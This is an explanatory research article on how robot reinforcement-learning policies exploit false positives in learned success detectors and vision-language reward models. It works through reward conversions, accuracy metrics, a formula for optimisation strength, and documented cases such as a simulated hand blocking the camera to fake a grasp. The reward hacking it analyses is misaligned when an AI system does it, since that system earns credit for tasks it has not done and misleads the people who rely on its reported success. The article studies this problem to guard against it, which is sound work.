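# How policies exploit false positives in learned success detectors

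## What a learned success detector is and how it becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After each attempt, a number called the reward measures how well it went, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later attempts earn more. For robots that work from camera images, the reward often comes from a success detector, a learned model that predicts from observations whether the robot has accomplished its task. Detectors make mistakes, and the training algorithm treats a mistaken reward the same as a correct one. If a detector scores a failed outcome as a success, training can make the robot produce that outcome more and more often, which robotics researchers call exploitation.

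### The training loop

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a real robot arm with seven joints the task of pushing a mug onto a coaster. The mug started each attempt in a different place, and an attempt counted as a success only if the mug ended up completely within the coaster. The control software's only input was a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, so it did not receive the arm's joint angles or the position of its hand.

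The state is the information available to the software at a given moment, here the latest image. (Strictly, the image is an observation, and the state is the physical arrangement behind it. The difference matters when a camera cannot show whether the mug is on the coaster or just in front of it.) An action is a commanded movement of the arm's hand. The policy, written π(a|s), is the learned rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action a in state s. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. Each step of an episode has a reward r, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected total, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes earlier rewards count more than later ones.

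Training runs as a loop. The policy picks an action, the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the software stores the step in a replay buffer. The algorithm then draws a batch of past steps from the buffer, computes their rewards, and uses them to update a critic, a second network that estimates how much future reward follows from an action in a given state. It also shifts the policy toward actions for which the critic's estimates are high. Singh and colleagues ran the mug task for about 6,200 steps, or some 90 minutes. Their algorithm recomputes the reward each time it draws an image from the buffer, so a change to the detector also changes the rewards for old steps.

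The requirement that the mug should end up on the coaster enters this loop only through r.

### Why people learn the detector

A programmer could try to write r by hand. To compute it from pixels, the software would have to find the mug and the coaster in every image and work out how they overlap, which is much of the perception problem that learning from images was supposed to avoid. Programmers usually add sensors instead. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) lists motion sensors on door handles, motion-capture markers on objects and scales underneath them, and points out that such equipment is poorly suited to rope, cloth or food. Some tasks allow a simple rule, though most don't. In *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training robots in the real world, the gripper holds a circuit board rigidly, so the position of the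 hand is enough to show whether the board has gone in.

A person could instead label every state, since people can usually tell at a glance whether the mug is on the coaster. Singh and colleagues reject this because a typical run collects tens or even hundreds of thousands of states. A learned detector is a compromise in which a person labels a small set of examples and a model uses them to label everything the robot encounters afterwards.

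### Classifiers and vision-language models

The simpler kind of detector is a success classifier, a small neural network for a single task. Someone collects images and labels each with y = 1 for success or y = 0 for failure. The network outputs a probability of success p for each image, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], summed over the images. This loss penalizes confident errors heavily. For an image of a true success, the loss is about 0.1 if the network outputs 0.9 and 2.3 if it outputs 0.1.

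Such a classifier takes little time to make, though each new task needs a new one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, typically collected 200 positive and 1,000 negative images per task by steering the robot by hand, which took about five minutes. They also collected extra examples where a classifier gave false positives or false negatives. The classifiers generally scored above 95% accuracy on evaluation data.

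A vision-language model takes images or video together with text, so it can judge many tasks, each described in a sentence. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) was an early example of this approach. It treated success detection as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot had inserted a medium gear. Human raters watched recordings and marked the frame at which the task was complete, settling disagreements by majority vote. The researchers cut the recordings into eight-frame clips and labelled each one "yes" if it ended in success and "no" otherwise. They then fine-tuned Flamingo, a model with three billion parameters, on these clips, changing only the layers that process images. For a simulated household they had 546,887 recorded trajectories. On tasks with unfamiliar wording, or with moved cameras and added objects, the fine-tuned model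 did better than detectors that engineers had built for each domain. It had more difficulty with ordinary first-person video of people.

The robot reward models of 2026 follow this line with broader robot data, and several score progress as well as success. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) rate a whole episode from 1 to 5. They chose this scale after finding in simulation that policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true reward, while policies trained on a learned binary reward did significantly worse. They also had to create examples of failure, because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction, so that a successful push of a mug becomes a failed attempt at a different task.

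*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a general vision-language model with four billion parameters on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot body. The model outputs a progress estimate and a success probability for every frame. The success output is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as a small classifier, but the loss gives extra weight to positive frames, which are scarce because only the last frame of a demonstration counts as a success. *TOPReward* (2026) needs no reward training because it derives the reward from the probabilities that an off-the-shelf vision-language model gives to its possible answers.

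### From score to reward

A detector produces a score, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a reward. There are three common conversions.

The most direct way to turn a detector's success probability p into a reward is to use it unchanged, r = p. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Robometer, using p at the last frame of an episode as the reward. Another way is to use the logarithm, r = log p, as SERL and Singh's team did. The logarithm is never positive, so the policy receives a penalty at every step, and the penalty shrinks as p approaches 1. Singh's team favours the logarithm partly because log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot nears its goal, which gives the policy some guidance before it has ever succeeded.

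The remaining conversion sets a threshold. The policy earns 1 and the episode ends when the detector's output exceeds it, and the policy earns 0 otherwise. Luo, Xu and colleagues used such a 0/1 reward with their small classifiers in 2024. In LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, Robometer returns a progress score by default but can instead return 1.0 or 0.0 according to a success threshold, as Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER* page describes. An example configuration in RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)* sets the threshold at 0.8 and lets the reward model trigger scene resets. Robometer's own recipe combines a progress reward with a small penalty per step and ends the episode once the success probability passes 0.6.

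An invented example shows how much reward each conversion gives for a false positive. Suppose the detector outputs 0.01 when the mug is far from the coaster and 0.97 when it is properly on it, but wrongly outputs 0.95 when the mug is just in front of the coaster and hides it from the camera. In a 20-step episode, the arm can reach this false-positive state by step 6 but needs until step 13 to actually succeed.

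| | Reward p | Reward log p | 1 if p > 0.8, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, mug far away | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 |
| One step, mug in front of the coaster | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1 |
| One step, mug on the coaster | 0.97 | −0.03 | 1 |
| Whole episode, false positive from step 6 | 14.3 | −23.8 | 1 (0.95 after a discount of 0.99 per step) |
| Whole episode, true success from step 13 | 7.9 | −55.5 | 1 (0.89 after the same discount) |

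The false positive earns more than the real success under every conversion because the arm reaches it sooner. With the probability, the policy collects nearly the full reward for each step it stays put. With the logarithm, it avoids nearly all further penalty. The threshold removes the reward for staying put, but it counts 0.95 as a full success, and stopping early means the arm never completes the task. Liang and colleagues saw this when they used RoboReward's scores both as reward and as a signal to stop. RoboReward often gave top scores for unrelated tasks, which ended episodes early and reinforced the wrong behaviour. Giving the probability as a reward only once, at the end of the episode, removes the advantage of speed. But the false positive still earns 0.95 and the real success 0.97, so the policy has little reason to prefer the real one.

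### Counting the errors

A false positive is a failure that the detector scores as a success, and a false negative is a success that it scores as a failure. Precision is the share of "success" verdicts that are correct. The invented counts below describe one detector that accepts 95% of successes and 4% of failures in each of two sets of images. The first set has the same proportions of successes and failures as the 2024 classifier data, and the second resembles early training, when the policy rarely succeeds.

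| | 200 successes, 1,000 failures | 20 successes, 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 190 | 19 |
| False negatives | 10 | 1 |
| False positives | 40 | 40 |
| True negatives | 960 | 960 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Precision | 82.6% | 32.2% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in both sets, yet two out of every three rewarded states in the second set are failures. Du and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so that a large class doesn't dominate the result. This improves on plain accuracy, but it doesn't reflect the change here either, since it is 95.5% in both columns. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), a study of simulated episodes already flagged as successes, uses the share of truly failed episodes that a detector catches as its main measure, on the ground that overall accuracy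 is misleading when one class dominates.

The counts in the table depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two successes score 0.97 and 0.60 and three failures score 0.95, 0.30 and 0.01, the success scores higher in five of the six success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. On 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts, *TOPReward* reports an AUROC of 0.965 for its larger model and 0.930 for Robometer's success output.

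A detector's AUROC depends on which failures it is computed over. In the drawer-opening task of *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.850 for Robometer over all of the starting policy's attempts. With wrong-object failures as the only failures, meaning the robot opened a different drawer from the one named, it was 0.539, barely above chance. The overall figure was higher because it included far more easy failures than wrong-object ones.

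### Why a false positive costs more than a false negative

Lin and colleagues explain why false positives and false negatives do very different damage once a policy trains on the detector's scores. A false positive rewards the policy for reaching a state that does not accomplish the task, which encourages it to return there. After a false negative, the policy gets no reward for a real success. If the detector rejects a mug on the coaster whenever the handle points left, the policy can still learn from the episodes in which the handle points right, though it may learn more slowly and end up somewhat worse.

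One experiment randomly flipped the true reward in a task where a robot arm had to reach a point in space. The arm still learned when a very large share of successes were turned into failures, but its performance dropped sharply as the share of failures turned into successes grew. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which studied rewards from vision-language models, also found that false positives did more harm than false negatives when it compared simulated reward models that each made only one kind of error.

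False positives also do more harm than false negatives when no training takes place. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) examined systems in which a vision-language model issues a series of commands and a success detector decides when to move on to the next one. Corrupting 10% of the detector's verdicts helped slightly. At higher rates, false positives hurt performance badly, probably because the system moved on before finishing the previous command, while false negatives had a moderate effect. The paper cautions that false negatives may do more harm with a real detector, which can keep missing the same success for a long time. In the study, errors were independent from one moment to the next, so the detector was likely to register a missed success shortly afterwards.

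False positives from a trained detector are probably also more harmful than random ones. Random errors aren't tied to particular states, so the policy can't learn to return to them. A trained detector gives the same image the same score every time, so if it scores the mug in front of the coaster at 0.95, it will do so whenever that image recurs. Singh and colleagues note that only states the classifier scores as successes can be false positives, and that training pushes the policy to visit those states. A false negative gives no reward, so the policy has no incentive to seek it out.

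## How optimization finds the states a detector gets wrong

A detector's test accuracy applies only to the fixed set of images it was measured on. Once the detector supplies the reward, it scores images from the policy's attempts, which change during training. Its accuracy can therefore fall substantially even though the detector stays the same.

Singh and colleagues attribute exploitation to the policy reaching states unlike any the classifier was trained on, where the classifier's probabilities may be wrong. The damage depends strongly on which failures people supplied as negative examples. Singh and colleagues argue that only negatives covering the entire state space would prevent exploitation altogether. People can't collect images of every possible failure, even for a task like putting a mug on a coaster.

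### From one accident to a habit

Suppose the mug-pushing robot earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends, whenever the detector's output exceeds 0.8. Early in training the arm moves almost at random, and in one attempt it leaves the mug just in front of the coaster. The detector wrongly outputs 0.95 there, so the robot earns the reward.

The software stores this last step in the replay buffer. Each time the algorithm draws the step, it uses the reward of 1 to move the critic's estimate for that action closer to 1. If each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance, an estimate that starts at 0 reaches 0.10 after one draw and about 0.65 after ten.

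The error then spreads backwards through the episode. The critic's target for an action is the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. With γ = 0.99, once the final step has a value near 1, the step before it gets a target of about 0.99, and the value ten steps before the end settles at about 0.90. States that earned no reward get high estimates because they lead to the false positive.

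The policy shifts toward actions with high estimates, so the arm leaves the mug in front of the coaster more often, and each visit adds another false positive to the buffer. An accidental real success would be reinforced in the same way. Which of the two the policy learns first depends largely on how often the arm reaches each by chance and how many moves each takes. A state that is easier to reach than the goal is usually found more often and in fewer moves, so the policy is likely to learn it first.

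### A formula for how far the policy moves

This loop gives the direction of the change but not its size. To calculate the size, researchers use an idealized version of training in which the policy earns reward but pays a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. Write τ for a whole execution, r(τ) for its reward, and π₀(τ) for the probability that the starting policy produces it. The new policy π maximizes

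J(π) = E_π[r(τ)] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)]. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows as π puts more probability on executions that were rare under the starting policy π₀. β is the penalty per unit of divergence, so 1/β measures optimization strength.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed this objective for language models and gave its exact solution:

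π*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) over all executions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the proof for whole trajectories, and it is short. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r(τ) = β[log π*(τ) − log π₀(τ) + log Z]. Putting this in place of r(τ) in the objective makes the log π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

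J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Training to this optimum thus multiplies the probability of each execution by exp(r/β) and then rescales. The ratio of the probabilities of any two executions a and b changes by a factor of exp((r(a) − r(b))/β), regardless of the other executions. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, all the probability goes to the execution with the highest reward, or to several if they tie. If only false positives get the detector's highest score, the optimal policy without a penalty never succeeds.

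### When an outcome becomes more frequent

Executions can be grouped by outcome, for example into true successes, false positives and ordinary failures. When optimization is weak, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. An outcome c with starting share p₀(c) then ends up with a share of about

p₀(c) · [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all executions)/β].

The bracket is larger than 1 exactly when the outcome's mean reward is above the overall mean. A false positive therefore becomes more likely if it scores better than the policy's average attempt, even if it scores worse than a real success. Early in training, most attempts are failures that score near zero, so the average is low and almost any false positive scores above it.

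Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition to explain why language models trained on human preferences become more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. They also give an exact expression for any optimization strength. The change in an outcome's share equals

p₀(c) · (1 − p₀(c)) · (A − B) / Z,

where A is the average of exp(r/β) over the executions with that outcome and B is the average over all the others. The product p₀(1 − p₀) is small for an outcome that the starting policy almost never or almost always produces, and this holds back its growth while optimization is weak. The exponential inside A can overcome that when optimization is strong.

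Luo and colleagues, who tested the rule on robots, note that the formula also holds within any subset of executions, so an outcome's share of the subset grows when its mean reward exceeds the subset's mean. They take the average over the executions an outcome competes with, meaning those the policy can trade against it. Suppose a robot nearly always stacks one of two cubes and training mostly affects which one it picks. Stacking the wrong cube then competes with stacking the right one, and failed grasps, which score low, don't belong in the comparison. The wrong stack becomes more common only if it scores higher on average than the right one.

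### A worked example

Suppose a starting policy truly succeeds in 5% of its attempts, reaches a false-positive state in 1%, and fails in some other way in 94%. A detector gives these outcomes rewards of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.10, respectively.

On the starting policy's attempts, the detector is right 99% of the time with a threshold of 0.5. It scores a random success above a random failure in 94 of 95 cases, an AUROC of 0.99. The mean reward is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.94 × 0.10 = 0.1485. True successes and false positives both score far above this, so both should become more common during training.

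At 1/β = 5, optimization multiplies the starting shares by e^4.5 = 90.0 for success, e^4.75 = 115.6 for the false positive and e^0.5 = 1.65 for the other failures. The products are 4.50, 1.16 and 1.55. Dividing each by their total, 7.21, gives new shares of 62.5%, 16.0% and 21.5%. The same calculation at other values of 1/β gives the following shares, rounded to one decimal place.

| 1/β | True success | False positive | Other failures | Mean reward | Detector accuracy |
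|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 5.0% | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.15 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 10.4% | 2.2% | 87.5% | 0.20 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% | 0.74 | 84.0% |
| 8.6 | 75.4% | 23.2% | 1.5% | 0.90 | 76.8% |
| 20 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 0.92 | 64.8% |
| 50 | 29.1% | 70.9% | 0.0% | 0.94 | 29.1% |

Up to an optimization strength of about 8.6, true success and exploitation of the false positive both rise because they replace ordinary failures. True success rises from 5% to 75% and exploitation from 1% to 23%, so an engineer who measured only true success might well conclude that the reward was sound.

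Beyond that point, almost no ordinary failures are left to replace, so the policy can earn more only by replacing successes worth 0.90 with false positives worth 0.95. True success then falls while the mean reward keeps rising. An outcome with a fixed reward becomes more frequent only while that reward is above the policy's mean, so true success peaks when the mean reaches 0.90. False positives become more common than successes at a strength of ln(5)/0.05, or about 32. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments in other settings, in which the training reward and the true reward rise together at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapses.

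*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, and that definition would miss most of the exploitation described here. Under it, a stand-in reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. The detector's scores qualify as a proxy because their correlation with true success is 0.90 across the starting policy's attempts. At a strength of 50, 71% of attempts end in the false-positive state, but true success is still almost six times its starting value, so the definition doesn't count this as hacking. True success drops below the original 5% only at a strength of about 91.

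### How the result depends on the error

Changing the example one number at a time shows which properties of the detector matter.

If the false positive scores 0.85 instead of 0.95, the detector ranks every success above every failure, so its AUROC on these attempts is 1. The false positive's share still grows from 1% to 10.4% at an optimization strength of 5 and peaks at about 11.6% near a strength of 7. It then falls to 6.9% at 20 and 1.6% at 50. Correct ranking prevents the takeover under strong optimization but not the early growth.

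Rarity gives little protection. The false positive overtakes success at an optimization strength of ln(ratio of their starting shares) divided by the difference in their rewards. Making the false positive 100 times rarer, so that it occurs once in 10,000 attempts, raises that strength from 32 to about 124, only about a fourfold increase.

The placement of the errors matters much more than their number. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of language models trained on unreliable rewards, describes the unreliability by two rates, the chance of accepting a wrong answer and the chance of rejecting a right one. Suppose the detector in the example still made false positives on one in 95 failures, but at random across all failures and independently each time. Every kind of failure would then have the same expected reward of about 0.11. True success would reach 73% at a strength of 5 and practically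 100% at 20, compared with 62.5% and 64.8% when all the errors fall on one state.

Mean rewards can also give the wrong prediction once optimization is no longer weak. Suppose 10% of attempts leave the mug in front of the coaster, and the detector scores a tenth of these attempts at 0.95, because of the exact camera angle, and the rest at 0.02. Another 5% of attempts succeed and score 0.90, and the remaining 85% fail in other ways and score 0.10. The mean reward for leaving the mug in front of the coaster is then 0.113, below the overall mean of 0.141. The weak-optimization rule predicts that this outcome will become less common, and at an optimization strength of 0.5 its share does fall, from 10% to 9.9%. At a strength of 5, its share rises to 17.5%, because the few attempts with very high scores dominate the exponential average. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare, very highly rewarded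 responses can reverse the direction of change in this way.

The strengths in the table apply to a single reward between 0 and 1 for a whole execution. Rewards given at every step add up, so the differences between executions can be far larger. Singh and colleagues use an algorithm that adds a bonus for random behaviour instead of a penalty for leaving the starting policy. Their objective is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and uniformly random actions as the reference. If the robot's movements have predictable results, the best policy under this objective gives each execution a probability proportional to exp(total reward). In the earlier 20-step mug example with the reward log p, the total was −23.8 for the early false positive and −55.5 for the later success. This difference of 31.7 makes the false-positive execution about 6 × 10¹³ times as probable as the successful one. Real training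 rarely gets near this optimum, but the ratio shows how weakly the randomness bonus discourages exploiting a false positive when reward accumulates over an episode.

### Why a low test error is no guarantee

A detector with very little error in testing may still lead to high regret, which is the true reward lost by following the policy that looks best under the learned reward instead of the policy that is best. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for this point.

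The paper also shows that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret if the data used to measure the error gives every state and action some probability. An average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/q on a state that makes up a fraction q of the data, so a small enough ε makes the reward nearly right everywhere. But ε may have to be very small. If one in 100,000 test images shows the mug in front of the coaster, the average error has to be below one in a million to ensure that the error on that state is below 0.1.

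For any fixed error, however small, there are data distributions under which a learned reward has that error and still leads to high regret. For example, a bad policy may keep to states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a learned reward can give the maximum score to everything this policy does and be exactly right everywhere else. Its average error is then below ε, yet the bad policy is optimal for it. Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for leaving a reference policy.

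This worst-case result proves that a harmful detector with low error can exist, but not that training a classifier on a particular set of images will produce one. Finding out whether it does requires checking how the detector scores the states the policy reaches.

A related theorem by Skalse and colleagues doesn't depend on test data. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a household robot should clean three rooms of equal value, but its reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic then outranks cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second policy does more of what the owner wants. The theorem covers all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, and it assumes a finite number of states and actions. Under these conditions, two reward functions are not hackable only if they rank every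 policy identically or one of them is constant. An imperfect success detector will almost never meet either condition.

The definition is strict, as the paper acknowledges. It counts a pair as hackable if improving on the proxy could ever make the true result worse, even through a policy that no training run would find. The paper also shows that for any finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, some rewards can't be hacked and aren't merely copies of the true one. The theorem does rule out a learned reward that is safe under unlimited optimization over all policies. The paper concludes that, in practice, hacking has to be prevented by limiting the available policies or controlling the optimization.

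### Behaviour the starting policy never showed

The exponential formula multiplies starting probabilities, so an execution with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. In real training, such executions can still appear, because exploration adds random variation to the robot's movements and each update to a neural network also changes its behaviour in situations the update didn't target. A policy that has learned to stop the mug slightly in front of the coaster may drift, through a series of rewarded variations, into hiding the coaster behind the gripper, which it never did at the start. For this reason, Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first-order description when they retrain a whole policy network.

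The formula also assumes that training can shift probability freely from one execution to another. A real policy uses the same network weights for every execution, so a better grip on the mug may make both the true success and the false positive more likely. Physical chance also limits these shifts, since the robot can choose to push the mug but not whether it slips. Shapira and colleagues add that common training algorithms approximate the formula only when they run close to convergence and the model is flexible enough to represent the result.

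Starting probabilities are hard to estimate from a small sample. If a false positive occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 512 attempts has a 95% chance of containing none. Reweighting a sample without any false positives predicts no exploitation, but a training run that collects tens of thousands of attempts will probably reach the state several times.

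## Documented false-positive states, sorted by cause

The mug that hides the coaster is an invented example, but researchers have recorded real and simulated robots earning reward for similar states. The cases below are sorted by why the detector was wrong. The state may look unlike anything in the training data, or the camera may not show whether the task succeeded. The robot may stop just short of the goal. A large vision-language model may report an event that never happened, or a detector may report success when the robot handled the wrong object. Some cases have several of these causes.

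A complete record of exploitation would contain an image of the state, the detector's score for it, the true outcome, and evidence that the state became more common during training. Few publications include all four. The cases from 2017 and 2018 are now of historical interest because they involve small networks trained for one task or one family of tasks, while the cases from 2026 involve vision-language models.

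### States unlike any training example

A vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for picking up dirt can dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) warned that a policy can exploit a learned classifier just as it can exploit this kind of hand-written reward. They added that it was unclear how to choose the classifier's negative examples.

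The VICE paper tested a classifier trained only once, on success states and an equal number of states reached by a randomly moving robot, and then trained a policy on its output. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. With the fixed classifier, it ended 2.71 metres from the goal on average over five runs. When the objective was to reach the goal at least once, rather than to be there at every step, it ended 3.93 metres away, farther than it had started, although the runs varied widely. Policies trained on the simulator's true reward ended 1.61 and 1.01 metres away under the two objectives, respectively. The fixed classifier also failed in a task where a simulated arm had to push a cylinder. VICE, the paper's own method, keeps adding the current policy's states as negatives and did far better on both tasks.

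These results fit the warning but don't prove it. The paper reports distances to the goal but not the classifier's scores where the robot ended up, and it describes no particular false-positive state. The robot may have exploited the classifier, or the classifier may have given it no useful direction.

A classifier trained on random negatives can fit all its training data and still give high scores to failures, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a mug starts at position 0, the coaster is at 30 cm, and random pushing never moves the mug more than 5 cm. A classifier whose only input is the position x could learn p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.4(x − 15))). This gives 0.998 on the coaster and less than 0.02 everywhere the random pushes went, so it is right on every training example. At 60 cm, past the coaster and perhaps off the table, it gives practically 1. A policy rewarded with p therefore loses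 no reward by pushing the mug past the coaster. Image classifiers are far more complicated, but their training examples also don't determine the scores of states far from both the positives and the negatives.

Xie, Singh and colleagues came closer to observing exploitation directly in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018). They wanted a classifier that could learn a new goal from five images of success, so they trained a network on many related tasks and adapted it to each new one. In one experiment, a simulated gripper had to arrange a rope of pearls into a given shape. They trained on 360 shapes and tested on 30 others.

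Xie and colleagues measured true success by aligning the centres of the finished rope and the target rope, then averaging the distance between corresponding pearls. The median distance over the test tasks was 0.27 when the policy was trained on the classifier's reward and 0.16 when it was trained on this distance directly. In most of the tasks with poor results, training had still raised the classifier's reward, so they concluded that the policy was exploiting the classifier's inaccuracies. Their method gave no reward below a confidence threshold, so the classifier must have been confident in its false positives.

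The problem was exposed by a disagreement between reward and distance, and that distance is easy to get only in a simulator. The paper neither shows a rope shape that the classifier wrongly accepted nor reports how many of the 30 tasks were affected.

The same paper also used its classifier on a real robot arm that had to arrange two objects that had not appeared in training. The robot planned its movements instead of learning a policy. A video model predicted what the camera would show after each of many possible movements, the classifier scored the predictions, and the arm carried out the best-scoring plan. Choosing the highest score from many candidates can favour the classifier's errors even when no policy is trained.

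The most common failure, which the paper illustrates with images, involved unfamiliar extra objects on the table, although about a third of the training images contained extra objects. About half of the failures in single-task trials came instead from the planner or the video model, which could predict a success that did not occur. The rest came from the classifier, but that group combines accepted failures with rejected successes, so the number of false positives is unknown.

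### Evidence missing from the camera view

A detector can also be wrong about a familiar-looking image because the image doesn't show whether the task succeeded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes a well-known case, though it used a reward learned from human comparisons and no success classifier. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the one with the better behaviour, and a network learned to give the chosen clips more reward. In one task, a simulated hand had to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the camera, although a side view would have shown a gap.

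This error comes from the labels. The network assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R is a clip's total reward. Suppose people can't tell the faked grasp from a real one and choose each half the time, but prefer either to an empty-handed attempt 95 times out of 100. A network that fits these choices perfectly gives the fake and the real grasp equal total rewards, each ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, above the empty-handed attempt's. More labels from the same camera would repeat the error, and a success classifier trained on them would learn it too.

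*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on scores from several vision-language models and reports that general-purpose models often mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, and a gripper near an object for one holding it. Policies learned to position the camera or the objects in ways that produced confident success predictions. One of the robot's two cameras was on its wrist, so the policy could change that view by moving the arm.

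The paper doesn't count occlusion errors separately, but it does report a related test of its own model, SOLE-R1. Training the model without general data on spatial relations and image comparison made its rewards easier to exploit. In one example, a partly hidden object led the model to detect a grasp that had not happened.

### Near misses and misperceived contact

Some failures differ from success only in a small physical detail, such as whether the fingers have closed around a handle. Lee and colleagues published three cases in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for reasoning about robots and physical scenes, misjudged such a failure. The model rated each attempt from 1 to 5, and the paper prints frames from each video beside the score.

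In one attempt, a robot arm had to pull a drawer out. The gripper missed the handle and collapsed to its right, and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The model again gave a 5, although the gripper still held the monkey above the towel in the last frame. The remaining error was a false negative, in which the robot opened the drawer but the model gave it only 2.

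The researchers then asked the model to describe each video in detail. It described the scenes accurately, down to the label on a can of green beans, but its accounts of the actions matched its mistaken scores. For the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box. For the monkey, it described the gripper lowering the toy onto the cloth. For the drawer that did open, the description ended with the gripper ready to grasp. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial visual evidence. The descriptions were requested separately, so they may not reflect how the model arrived at its scores, but they show that it can report contact that never took place.

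They also trained real robots on these two tasks with different reward sources. Training started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations of many tasks, and lasted 6,000 steps. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
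| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

After training with Gemini's scores, the robot placed the monkey correctly in two of 20 trials, compared with one before training. The policy may have learned to hold the monkey above the towel, since that earned full marks at least once, or false negatives may have weakened the reward for real successes. The paper doesn't report how often the policy reached the hovering state before and after training, so it doesn't show that exploiting the detector's errors caused the poor result.

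Lee and colleagues also tested how much artificial examples of failure help by training a four-billion-parameter RoboReward model on different mixtures of data. Its average error on their benchmark was 0.845 points when training included both successful videos cut short and videos paired with a changed instruction, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind. A video of a successful placement that stops just before the gripper lets go looks much like the monkey held above the towel. But the average error also counts false negatives and smaller misjudgements, so it doesn't measure near misses alone.

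Artificial failures don't remove the problem entirely. Liang and colleagues, who built the competing model Robometer, plotted its progress scores alongside RoboReward's as a robot carried a marker towards a pen holder and dropped it. Robometer's score fell sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stayed high. A competitor chose this single example, but the paper shows the frames and the scores together.

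### Policies trained on the scores of general vision-language models

Schroeder and colleagues' failure analysis, the broadest comparison here, tests whether training raises the score without raising success. Their robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations or success labels. A vision-language model watched each attempt and estimated progress towards a goal stated in words, and that estimate was the only reward. The 40 tasks, such as opening a door or pushing a can, came from four groups of simulated environments and a real robot. Each vision-language model judged all its tasks with a fixed prompt and no task-specific adjustment.

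The researchers compared SOLE-R1, which they had trained for this purpose, with general models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, seven with GPT-5 and five with Gemini 3 Pro.

To explain the failures, Schroeder and colleagues compared two numbers for each task. Perceived success was the highest progress the model predicted during an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success was the highest true reward during an attempt, averaged the same way. They classified tasks with high perceived and low true success as reward hacking, meaning that the policy had exploited the model. When both numbers were low, they called the failure signal-limited, meaning that the model detected that the robot had not succeeded, but its scores were too flat or noisy to show the policy which movements helped.

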